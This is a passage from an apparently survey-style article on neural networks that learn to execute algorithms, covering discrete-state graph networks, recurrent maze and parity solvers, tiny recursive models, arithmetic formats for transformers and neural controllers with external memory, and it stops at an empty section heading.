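Before the breadth-first search networks flooded, error built up in their hidden vectors while every visible answer was still correct. Breadth-first search itself can't fail this way, because a node is either reached or not, and nothing else passes to the next step. Several groups have tried to give networks the same property by making every step end in one of a finite number of states.

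### Why small errors disappear

Suppose a network with no mistakes so far has a probability h of making one at the next step, and it never recovers from a mistake. It gets all K steps right with probability $(1-h)^K$. With h = 1%, this probability is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, use this formula to explain why looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly, fail on long problems. Their networks had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. On 29-link chains, one network's confidence in the correct item fell from 0.98 at the fifth link to 0.71 at the sixteenth, and errors tended to persist. A vector could also still decode to the right value after the network could no longer use it. After some extra loops, the vector for one intermediate item decoded correctly 97% of the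 time, but the score for the step that had to use it fell from 0.65 to 0.04.

Rounding removes this kind of drift. Suppose a reached mark should stay at 1, but each step returns only 93% of the value it receives. Without rounding, the mark falls below one half at the tenth step. If the network rounds it to 0 or 1 after every step, 0.93 becomes 1 again, so every step starts from 1.

Rounding can't repair an error larger than one half, but it makes the remaining problem finite. If each step depends on a limited number of combinations of states, and the network handles all of them correctly, then h is exactly zero and the number of steps no longer matters. The proof by Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues relies on this kind of rounding. The number of trained copies they need to average grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and nodes.

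### Neural Execution Engines

An early version of the idea appeared in *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020). Yan and colleagues trained a standard transformer on selection sort, which repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number from a list. It learned to sort lists of up to 8 numbers reasonably well but sorted fewer than 10% of 100-number lists correctly. A transformer assigns some amount of attention to each number, and on longer lists this attention spread over several numbers instead of concentrating on one. The network then often output the same number several times.

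At each step, their replacement outputs a number in binary and a pointer to one position in the list. A small additional network uses the pointer to update a mask that hides the numbers already sorted. The mask replaces a hidden vector as the record of the algorithm's progress. After training on lists of up to 8 numbers, the network sorted lists of up to 100 without error.

Yan and colleagues also combined separately trained modules into larger algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm, they reused their minimum-finding module without retraining it and added a module that performs addition. Accuracy was 100% at nearly every graph size up to 100 nodes, and never below 99.98%. The addition module correctly added all unseen pairs when training covered all 256 eight-bit numbers, and 96.5% of unseen pairs when training covered only 64 of those numbers.

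The number of bits limits route length, since eight bits can't represent a length above 255. The designers also wrote the program that connects the modules, so the networks learned the steps of Dijkstra's algorithm but not its loop.

### Dropping the memory of earlier steps

Most networks trained on CLRS-30 pass both the predicted hints and a hidden vector for each node from one step to the next. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, point out that the hints already contain the algorithm's whole state, so the hidden vectors should be unnecessary. In insertion sort, for example, the current order and the position of the next number to insert determine every later step.

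They tested this by removing only the hidden vector. The resulting network, ForgetNet, did better than the original on 23 of the 30 tasks and worse on the other seven. Bohde and colleagues attribute the worse results to early training, when the first step's predictions are still wrong. The second step then learns from wrong inputs, and the problem grows with each later step. A hidden vector gives later steps another connection to the true input.

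G-ForgetNet therefore keeps the hidden vector but multiplies each entry by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate. An extra loss term penalises open gates. On Floyd-Warshall, the gates let the old vectors through early in training and had almost closed by the end. The table gives average scores on 64-element inputs over ten runs.

| Task | With hidden vector | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
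| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Quickselect | 1.5% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Average of all thirty | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

G-ForgetNet beat the original network on every task. However, on depth-first search it lost a third of the gain from removing the vector completely, so training doesn't always teach the network to use the gate well. Both designs still pass real numbers between steps, because the predicted hints include probabilities and distances, and small errors in those can build up.

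### Discrete states with exact numbers alongside

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, close that gap by allowing each node and edge only a fixed set of states. In breadth-first search, a node is either discovered or not, and an edge either is or isn't a pointer from a node to its parent. The network combines three features.

After every step, the network scores the possible states for each node and edge and keeps only the highest-scoring one. This hard choice gives no gradient, for the same reason that a built-in solver gives none. Training therefore starts with soft mixtures of states and gradually sharpens them until they are almost hard.

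The network also uses hard attention, so each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. Ordinary attention mixes the messages of all neighbours, and the weight on the right message can shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside the states, because rounding would lose their values. A flag marks the edge with the smallest (or largest) number, but it only breaks ties between neighbours in equally important states. The states also determine whether to add 1 to each stored number, whether to keep it, and whether to push it to a neighbouring node or edge.

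These operations are enough for shortest paths. In the four-node graph, once B has its final distance of 2, B can push that distance onto the edge B–C. The edge keeps its length of 3 and adds the 2, which gives 5. The edge A–C holds 7 + 0 = 7. C then selects the edge with the smaller number and replaces its old value with 5. The network learns when to apply each operation, and the addition is ordinary arithmetic.

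Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on execution traces from graphs of at most 16 nodes, with full teacher forcing. The usual drawback of teacher forcing doesn't apply here, because a correct prediction is identical to the true state. The table shows the share of nodes predicted correctly on 1,600-node graphs, with GIN and PGN, two of the standard networks from SALSA-CLRS, for comparison.

| Task | GIN | PGN | Discrete network |
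|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 86.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 17.8% | 23.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 36.9% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Prim | 43.2% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Independent set | 79.2% | 98.9% | 100% |

On the first four tasks, neither standard network got any 1,600-node graph entirely right. The discrete network got all of them right in all five training runs. It was also perfect on a sixth task, finding the distance from a node to the farthest node. One shared network learned all six algorithms equally well. Without the rounding, the network did no better than the standard ones.

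### Proving that a trained network is correct

Perfect scores on 1,600 nodes say nothing certain about 1,601, but the finite set of states allows a proof. Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, a web page about the same work, explains it for breadth-first search. The researcher first checks that an undiscovered node always gives a discovered neighbour a higher attention score than an undiscovered one. The next check is to run every possible pair of state and message through the network:

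| Node's state | State of the neighbour that sends the message | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not discovered | Not discovered | Not discovered |
| Not discovered | Discovered | Discovered, with a pointer to that neighbour |
| Discovered | Either | Discovered |

Every node receives exactly one message however many neighbours it has, so no graph can produce a case outside this list. If the network passes every check, each step is correct whenever the previous one was, so the whole run is correct on a graph of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran these checks on their trained networks. Training is not guaranteed to succeed from every starting point, but the checks would detect a failed training run.

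Unlike the shortest-path guarantee by Nerem and colleagues, this proof needs no special training graphs, but it must be repeated for each trained network.

Hard attention limits what one step can do. For example, a node can't average its neighbours' values, so some CLRS-30 algorithms don't fit the current design. Floyd-Warshall and other algorithms that work on pairs of nodes would require further changes to the design. The true trace also sets the number of steps, as in the original CLRS-30 set-up.

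### How a standard network sorts

Sorting is a harder test than breadth-first search because each comparison in insertion sort depends on the result of the one before. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) first examined what the standard CLRS network learns when trained on insertion sort's hints.

Over 1,000 training steps, the error on the final answer fell quickly, while the error on the hints barely moved. The researchers then ran the network on 64 lists of 16 numbers and applied the output decoder after every processing step, instead of only after the last. The decoded output was fully sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

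The network was not inserting one number at a time, much like the hint-free sorting networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had examined earlier. The decoding test doesn't show which procedure the network used instead. Bohde and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps, and a longer run might have fitted the hints better.

### A discrete network for insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that can hardly do anything except insertion sort. It places the list on a chain, with one node per position and edges only between neighbouring positions. Every node holds a number and one of six states:

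- *i*: the left number in the current comparison
- *k*: the right number in the comparison, which is the one being inserted
- *j*: the position where the current insertion started
- *j and k*: both roles at once, at the start of an insertion
- *next j*: the position where the next insertion will start
- *inactive*: no role at present

For example, suppose insertion sort has turned the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 into 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 and now has to insert the 3:

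| Numbers | States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | –, –, i, j and k, next j | 5 > 3, so swap |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | –, i, k, j, next j | 4 > 3, so swap |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | i, k, –, j, next j | 2 < 3, so stop |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | –, –, –, i, j and k | 5 > 1, so swap |

Each edge carries a bit that gives the result of comparing two numbers, so the network only has to learn how to use the result. A small module determines whether a position takes its neighbour's number, which produces the swaps. An attention layer combines the states of neighbouring positions, and four outputs then give the bits that encode the next state. Only these bits and the numbers pass to the next step, as in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design.

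In the third row of the table, the last position has to become *j and k* because the comparison between the first two positions caused no swap, but information moves only one place along the chain per step. The designers therefore added a virtual node, which reads every edge and sends a summary to all positions. It was also trained to predict whether the current insertion continues or ends.

The network trained only on lists of 16 random numbers and received the true state at every step. In testing, it used its own predictions instead.

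| List length | Sorted correctly, full training | Sorted correctly, without the target for the virtual node |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 0% |

The longest lists are a harder test than their length suggests. A random list of 16 needs 60 swaps on average, and a list of 128 needs more than 4,000. If the network made an error on one swap in a thousand, it would sort fewer than 2% of the lists of 128 correctly.

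The second result column comes from a network with the same architecture, still trained with the correct states and numbers as targets. Its virtual node could get all the information about the end of an insertion through the edges. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected the network to learn to find this information, but it failed even on lists of the same length as those in training.

Perfect scores on lists of up to 128 numbers don't prove that the network will work on longer ones. The virtual node uses ordinary soft attention over all edges, and a list of n numbers has 2(n − 1) edges, counting both directions. If the two edges that matter score 8 points higher than all the others, they receive 99.5% of the attention on a list of 16 and 96% on a list of 128, but only 23% on a list of 10,000. Hard attention, as in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, would avoid this.

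### What was left to learn

Mylonas and Spyropoulos openly discuss how much they had to provide. The designers supplied:

- the chain, which limits exchanges to neighbouring positions
- the result of every comparison
- the six states and their codes
- a separate path for the numbers, built for copying them from a neighbour
- the virtual node, with access to the whole list
- the correct states and numbers at every step of training
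- the signal that an insertion has ended

A programmer could write the rules for swapping and for updating states in a few lines. The swapping rule takes two states and one comparison bit as input, so there are 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 combinations. The right answer is to copy the number in only four of them, when one position is *i*, the other is *k* or *j and k*, and the left number is larger. The rule for states covers what happens after a swap and at the end of an insertion. After a swap, *i* becomes *k*, the position to its left becomes *i*, and the old *k* becomes inactive, or *j* if it had both roles. When an insertion ends, *next j* becomes *j and k*, *j* becomes *i*, the position after the old *next j* becomes the new *next j*, and the rest become inactive.

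The study is therefore more informative about training than about sorting. Once the states are discrete, a network can repeat a simple rule thousands of times without error, but gradient descent did not find even that rule until the designers added a target for the one piece of information it was missing. Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed only that target, so their experiment doesn't show which of the other items are necessary.

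Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left somewhat more to training. Their network learned from the traces which neighbour to select and which operations to apply to the numbers, but the states themselves still came from the hints.

### Discovering the states without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train a discrete network on final answers alone. They chose breadth-first search because it needs few steps and few states. Without hints to define the states, they had to choose the number of states themselves. They tried many settings, including different graph sizes and amounts of training, but no network reached a perfect score on the validation graphs.

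The best networks learned to use their node states to record each node's distance from the source. A network with k states found most parents correctly up to distance k, but beyond that it ran out of states and no longer followed breadth-first search. A network with enough states could therefore be perfect on every validation graph and still fail on a deeper one.

Two node states and two edge states are enough for breadth-first search, and a network with so few states cannot count. If such a network scored perfectly on sufficiently varied graphs, that would imply that it works on graphs of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore recommend looking for networks that reach a perfect validation score with as few states as possible.

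## General recurrent networks and transformers that learn their own procedure

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could not get a discrete network to learn breadth-first search from final answers alone. Less constrained networks have done better on similar tasks without hints or a prescribed algorithm. Some repeat a general-purpose block of layers, with more repetitions on harder problems. Others are transformers that write out their working as text, and the designers tend to put their knowledge into the format of the training text.

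### Repeating one block for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on running parity. For each bit of a string, the network must output 1 if the number of ones up to and including that bit is odd, and 0 otherwise, so the answer for 1, 0, 1, 1 is 1, 1, 0, 1. Their network passes the string through a block of four layers, in which each position receives input only from nearby positions, then repeatedly feeds the result back through the same block. The researchers trained it on 32-bit strings with about ten passes, and ran more passes on longer strings. Networks of this kind are called recurrent solvers.

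At a fixed depth of 44 layers, the solver got 31% of 40-bit strings entirely right, against 25% for an ordinary network with separate weights in every layer. Extra passes, which the ordinary network cannot use, raised the solver's score above 90%. A solver trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 passes solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% with five more passes. On the parity task, the solver settled the earliest bits first and worked along the string, much as a person would.

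The network keeps a state at every position, lets neighbouring positions interact and applies the same operation at each step. On a grid, this is most of the structure of breadth-first search, although the design doesn't specify an algorithm. The network has to learn what the state should contain and how to update it.

### Overthinking

These early solvers were prone to overthinking, meaning they could lose a right answer by running for too long. A follow-up by largely the same group, *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), named the problem and proposed two changes.

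One change is recall, which feeds the original problem into the block at every pass. The earlier solver received the problem only once, so it could not recover if its internal vectors were corrupted. Bellman-Ford also has recall, since it rereads the edge lengths at every step.

The other is progressive loss, which stops the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular pass number. If training allows at most 30 passes, the procedure runs the block a random number of times, say 12, and treats the result as a fresh starting point. It then runs the block another random number of times, say 7, and trains the network to give the right answer at the end. The weights are adjusted based only on those 7 passes, so the network has to improve whatever state it receives.

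| Design | 512-bit strings, trained on 32 bits | 59 × 59 mazes, trained on 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | Fails |
| Progressive loss only | A handful solved | Fails |
| Recall only | About 97%, with twice as many passes | 83% |
| Both | 97% after about 200 passes | 97% |

The best maze solver also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 without error, and got only one pixel out of 166,464 wrong in 20 of the others. Recall also lets a solver recover from interference. When the researchers replaced its internal vectors halfway through one maze with those from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input.

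Later work found problems with these remedies. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, summarise evidence that small solvers trained with progressive loss can still overthink unless the design also limits how sharply each pass can change the state. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tested the released maze network on 32 mazes per size. The network solved every 9 × 9 maze at every pass from the 25th to the 120th, but solved none when the test froze each pixel's internal vector as soon as that pixel's answer had settled. Evidently, the network still needed to update these vectors after the visible answer was final.

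Another approach is to learn when to stop. In *PAR* (2026), models track a set of items through a series of swaps, with up to 32 swaps in training and 512 in testing. Solvers that used one pass per swap were accurate at exactly the correct number of passes, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero within a few more. With a learned stopping signal, *PAR* reached 93% accuracy at 512 swaps without being told the length, compared with 56% for an earlier repeated-block design, though both results varied a lot between training runs.

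### NeuralSolver

Recall and progressive loss were added to a fairly heavy block. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) keeps recall but replaces the block with a single gated layer, a convolutional version of the LSTM. The model does not overthink, even though it is trained without progressive loss. For tasks with one answer per image, such as the next move in a maze, it takes the maximum of its outputs over all positions, and training moves from smaller images to larger ones.

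The table compares it with Bansal and colleagues' solver and an ordinary deep network. Sizes are in bits or pixels across. The mazes of 24 and 124 pixels are the same 9 × 9 and 59 × 59 mazes as before.

| Task | Training size | Test size | NeuralSolver | Earlier solver | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 32 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mazes | 24 | 124 | 100% | 91.1% | 0% |
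| Mazes with thin walls | 11 | 61 | 99.97% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Next move in a maze | 7 to 15 | 129 | 100% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Next move towards a visible goal | 6 to 20 | 128 | 100% | 64.3% | 56.8% |

NeuralSolver's maze version has 53,000 weights, compared with 784,000 for the earlier solver. The 91.1% is an average over ten training runs with a standard deviation of 27 points, so one or two runs probably failed badly while the rest were close to perfect. The scores for all the recurrent designs are also somewhat too high, because Esteves and colleagues report the best accuracy at any number of passes.

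The new parts built in some knowledge of the tasks. When the researchers replaced the maximum with an average, accuracy on the next-move maze task fell from 100% to 82%. Without the gradual increase in image size, accuracy on the task with a visible goal fell to 64%.

### Which kinds of harder maze a solver can handle

All of these maze tests changed little besides size. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (AAAI 2026), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues varied three properties separately. They tested the released solver from Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net, an implicit network, which repeats its block until the state stops changing. Both had been trained only on 9 × 9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end.

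| Change | Bansal and colleagues' solver | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Larger mazes, up to 99 × 99 | Every test maze solved with 3,000 passes | Nearly perfect up to 59 × 59, then weaker |
| Start with more than one open neighbour | From 100% to 72% at 9 × 9 | From 100% to 94% at 9 × 9 |
| Loops in the maze | Accuracy drops quickly | Nearly the same drop |

The solvers generalised to larger mazes but failed on the other two changes. Extra passes did not help with either, and the loss from moving the start was about the same at every maze size.

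The solver's errors on mazes with loops suggest that it learned dead-end filling, a simple maze algorithm that blocks off every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the solution remains. In the four-node graph, with A as the start and D as the goal, the algorithm removes nothing because A, B and C form a loop, so its answer wrongly includes B as well as the direct route through C. The solver's output matched that of dead-end filling, including the wrong answers, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes.

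Dead-end filling suits a repeated local block well because it needs only one bit per cell and none of its values grow with the maze. It is a shortcut that is always right on the training mazes, but the network had not learned it exactly either. Dead-end filling works wherever the start is, whereas the solver often failed when the start had several open neighbours.

Retraining the solver with just a few loops in the 9 × 9 mazes made it far more accurate on mazes with loops but less able to handle larger mazes, and its answers no longer matched any algorithm that Knutson and colleagues could identify. They also found that on most mazes the original solver's internal state ends up alternating between two values while its answer stays correct, so a rule that stops the network once its state stops changing would never take effect on those mazes.

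### Hierarchical and tiny recursive models

In 2025, networks that apply the same block repeatedly attracted wide attention for solving puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one such network, HRM, which has 27 million weights and learned from only about 1,000 examples per task. Its design, inspired by the brain, combines two small transformers, one that updates its state often and one that updates rarely. HRM solved 55% of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of 30 × 30 mazes with long solutions. It scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three example grids and apply it to a new grid.

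The organisation behind ARC-AGI then changed the model's parts one at a time. The tests in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gave these results:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both transformers with one ordinary transformer of the same total size | Within about 5 points, without any tuning |
| Feed the output back in once during training, instead of never | Up 13 points |
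| Eight rounds of refinement instead of one | About doubles |
| Train only on the 400 tasks used for evaluation | Down from 41% to 31% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The two-level hierarchy that gave the model its name therefore mattered little. The outer refinement loop mattered most, mainly during training. Training with many refinement rounds improved predictions by more than 15 points, even when the model ran only one round at test time. The model also learns a separate code for each puzzle and cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it did not learn in training.

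*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes six times from the question, the answer and the old notes, then updates the answer once from the notes. Three repeats of these seven updates make 42 layers, and training can repeat this sequence up to 16 times on the same puzzle. On Sudoku, the first answer might be a full grid with several errors, which later rounds correct. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes with at most 7 million weights.

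Researchers disagree about how much of even this structure is necessary. TRM's Sudoku score fell to 71.9% when its answer and notes were merged into one state. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) got a single state to work by making it a set of fast and slow running averages and reading the answer only from the slow ones. Their version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes. The two-level design seems to help because it delays new results from reaching the answer, which makes memorising the training puzzles harder.

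The way errors are sent back through a network during training can also matter more than its architecture. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recover the missing operators in arithmetic expressions with results from 0 to 101, then tested them on results from 102 to 201. They compared two ways of sending errors back through the same number of passes. The first gave 99.6% accuracy on the training range and 17.9% on the larger one, while the second gave 96.3% and 71.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap on the larger range is very large, and choosing by accuracy on the training range would have selected the network that generalised worse.

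Running more passes at test time helps only on some tasks. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a tiny recursive model reached 94% of its final score after the first step. By contrast, *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the apparent failures at the usual limit of 16 steps were computations that had not finished.

These models' scores provide little evidence about whether they generalise to larger puzzles, because their training and test puzzles have the same dimensions. TRM's best Sudoku version contains a matrix with a weight for every pair of positions in the sequence, so it cannot take a larger grid as input. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a related model on 9 × 9 Sudokus, and the model solved none of the 16 × 16 or 25 × 25 ones, although its partial scores were well above chance.

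Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, regained transfer to larger puzzles by applying the same training methods to a GNN. The designer supplies a graph connecting the parts of a puzzle that constrain each other, such as the cells in one row of a Sudoku, and the network learns how to reason with those constraints. With 16,000 weights, it solved 99% of the hard Sudokus, and a version trained to place queens on 10 × 10 chessboards also worked on boards up to 16 × 16.

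### Execution traces as text

An ordinary transformer reads a sequence of tokens and generates its answer one token at a time, basing each on all the tokens before it. A designer can put an algorithm's steps into the training text without changing the architecture.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two small language models, T5 and GPT-2, on the successive states of optimal solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. T5 solved 97% of new block-restacking puzzles at those sizes and 81% at sizes 8 to 10. GPT-2 solved at most 25% at the training sizes and none at the larger ones. On three other types of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, both models solved almost no instances, even at the training sizes.

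The models already failed the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, so accumulating errors cannot be the main reason for their failure. The researchers partly blame such errors, since moving seven disks takes 127 moves and moving ten takes 1,023. A shortage of examples is a simpler explanation, because the benchmark has only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles at the training sizes.

The order of the text may explain part of GPT-2's failure. GPT-2 encodes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The training text put the current state before the goal, so the model had to encode the state without information about the goal. T5's encoder processes both together. Putting the goal first would remove this obstacle without changing the network.

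### One addition, written four ways

Addition clearly shows how much the format matters. To write 478 + 365 = 843 from left to right, a network has to produce the 8 first, and that digit depends on whether 78 + 65 reaches 100. In a 100-digit sum, the first digit can depend on every other column.

| Format | Text | How to find the digits for the tens place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 478+365=843 | Work out every carry from the right first |
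| Reversed | 874+563=348 | Look back 4 and 8 places |
| Reversed, with place marks | a8 b7 c4 + a5 b6 c3 = a3 b4 c8 | Look for the two earlier b's |
| Scratchpad | 8+5=13, write 3, carry 1; 7+6+1=14, write 4, carry 1; 4+3+1=8, write 8 | As in the reversed format, but with the carry written down |

Reversing the digits removes the long dependence. For the tens place, the network adds 7 and 6, plus a carry that it can infer because 8 + 5 in the previous column is more than 9. If the previous column's digits add to exactly 9, the network can check the answer digit it just wrote, which is 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there isn't.

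Longer sums are still a problem because the distance back to the digits being added changes with length. The two digits are 4 and 8 places back in three-digit sums, but 21 and 42 places back in 20-digit sums. A network that has learned fixed distances from short sums therefore reads the wrong positions in longer ones. Place marks solve this, because the rule "find the matching letter" does not depend on length.

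*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) popularised the scratchpad, which is intermediate working that a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad turns hints into text, so the model can split a calculation too long for its fixed number of layers into many short ones. But the model must still work out which parts of the text to attend to. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that models of every size did poorly on longer problems after ordinary fine-tuning, while scratchpad examples in a large model's prompt helped a great deal. The thousands of tokens that GPT-6 Astra wrote for each graph problem in Mohsenvand's test also served as a scratchpad.

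### Positions that match digit places

Designers can also put the marks in the network's position codes, the vectors that tell a transformer where each token stands. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave each digit a code for its place within its own number. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, their transformers reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Codes for places beyond the 20th would normally go untrained, so the researchers started the count at a random place in each training example, which requires setting a maximum length in advance.

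Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave the same position number to all digits of the same place value. A one-layer transformer trained on additions of up to 30 digits then generalised to 200 digits. In both cases the designers supplied part of the schoolbook method, the rule that columns line up, and the networks had to learn how to add two digits and a carry.

### The RASP-L conjecture

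Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do, such as changing each token separately or selecting earlier tokens that meet a condition. RASP-L programs can compare positions but cannot do arithmetic with them, so "look back n + 1 places" is not allowed.

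Copying is a good test of the conjecture. To copy 7, 3, 9, a program can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and output the token that followed it, which is easy in RASP-L. This fails for 7, 3, 7, 9 because two different tokens follow a 7. As the conjecture predicts, transformers generalised to longer strings when all tokens were different and failed when tokens repeated. Plain addition, which needs arithmetic on positions, also failed to generalise, but marking the digits' places and reversing the answer greatly improved its generalisation.

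The conjecture is a useful guide for choosing a format, but it isn't a theorem. It describes only a tendency and doesn't define how short a program must be, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. The designer also has to know a solution well enough to rewrite the task so that a short program exists.

Some tasks require running a short program many times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) handles such tasks by repeating a transformer block a number of times that depends on the problem's length. Training uses only the final answers and the correct number of repetitions for each length, and that number is part of the algorithm.

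### Turing Programs

Place marks suit addition and little else. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for one format that would suit any algorithm. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that changes one cell of a tape at a time. Their scratchpad writes the whole tape out again after every step, with a small change near the machine's current position. In a simplified version, the example becomes:

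1. 478 + 365
2. 47 + 36, carry 1, answer 3
3. 4 + 3, carry 1, answer 43
4. Answer 843

Each line copies the one before except for a few symbols, so the network mostly needs to copy reliably. Repeated digits make copying difficult, so the researchers used a position scheme that limits some parts of the attention to the last few tokens. These parts can match a short run of digits instead of a single one.

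After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. It also generalised on randomly generated Turing machines, which supports the claim that the format is not limited to arithmetic. The format needs a lot of text, though. In the simplified version, adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 15,000 digits of text, and doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the amount of text.

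The designer supplies the whole algorithm by writing a program for the task and turning its runs into training text. The network learns to execute the steps, as a neural executor does, and only the format carries over from one task to another.

### Training on its own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept a standard transformer and standard position codes but expanded the training data in rounds. A network that has learned short sums can usually solve slightly longer ones, so the researchers added its answers to these to the training set, retrained it, and repeated the process with longer sums. Over many rounds, networks went from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, with no sign that the improvement was levelling off. The method also worked on string tasks and mazes.

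A wrong answer in one round becomes a training target in the next, so the method depends on keeping errors rare. It worked without checks when the digits were reversed, but with digits in the ordinary order it needed two filters. One discarded suspiciously short answers, and the other discarded answers on which several separately trained networks disagreed. Neither filter requires the correct answers.

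The designer supplies less of the algorithm here than in the other transformer methods, but still provides the digit order, the filters and a sequence of problem sizes that increases in steps small enough for the network to manage. The network also never has to generalise far beyond its training range, because by the time it reaches 100 digits it has trained on sums nearly that long.

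## Neural controllers that learn programs over external memory

A transformer with a scratchpad has to find the right place in a text that grows with every step. In another design, a small network called the controller learns to move around an external memory that holds the intermediate results. At each step the controller reads the symbol at its position, writes a symbol there and moves on. A Turing machine similarly combines a fixed table of rules with a tape of unlimited length. A larger problem needs more tape and more steps, but the rules stay the same.

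The table can be very small. One machine that adds binary numbers by the schoolbook method has 11 internal states and four symbols (0, 1, the plus sign and the blank), so its table covers at most 44 combinations of state and symbol, however long the numbers are. Finding the table by training is hard because gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas a tape holds discrete symbols, and because examples of finished sums don't show the states.

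### Memories that gradient descent can train

*Neural Turing Machines* (2014), by Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of Google DeepMind, made memory access smooth by having the controller read a weighted average of all memory locations instead of a single one. The memory is a table of N locations that each hold a vector, and the controller is an ordinary feedforward or recurrent network, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains. If the controller gives the right location a weight of 0.9 and a neighbour 0.1, the result is slightly wrong, but training can push the first weight towards 1.

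The system learned to copy and sort sequences from inputs and correct outputs alone. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) reports that a system trained to copy 20 items kept working in tests of up to 100 items, while an LSTM without the memory got rapidly worse beyond 20. But every read accesses every memory location, so each step takes longer as the memory grows. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) lists growing memories of this kind among the designs whose computing time increases very rapidly.

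The Neural GPU, which Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2015, keeps the whole problem on a grid of cells and updates all cells at once with the same weights, without a separate controller. After training on about 200,000 examples with up to 20 binary digits, it multiplied random 2,000-digit binary numbers without error.

A year later, Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed on sums with long carries and on symmetric inputs, and that its success depended on the random seed. In the binary sum 1111 + 1, the carry passes through every column, but the longest carry in a random 2,000-digit binary sum typically runs through only about ten. A network can therefore pass many random tests without being able to move a carry through a hundred columns.

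### Programs that call themselves

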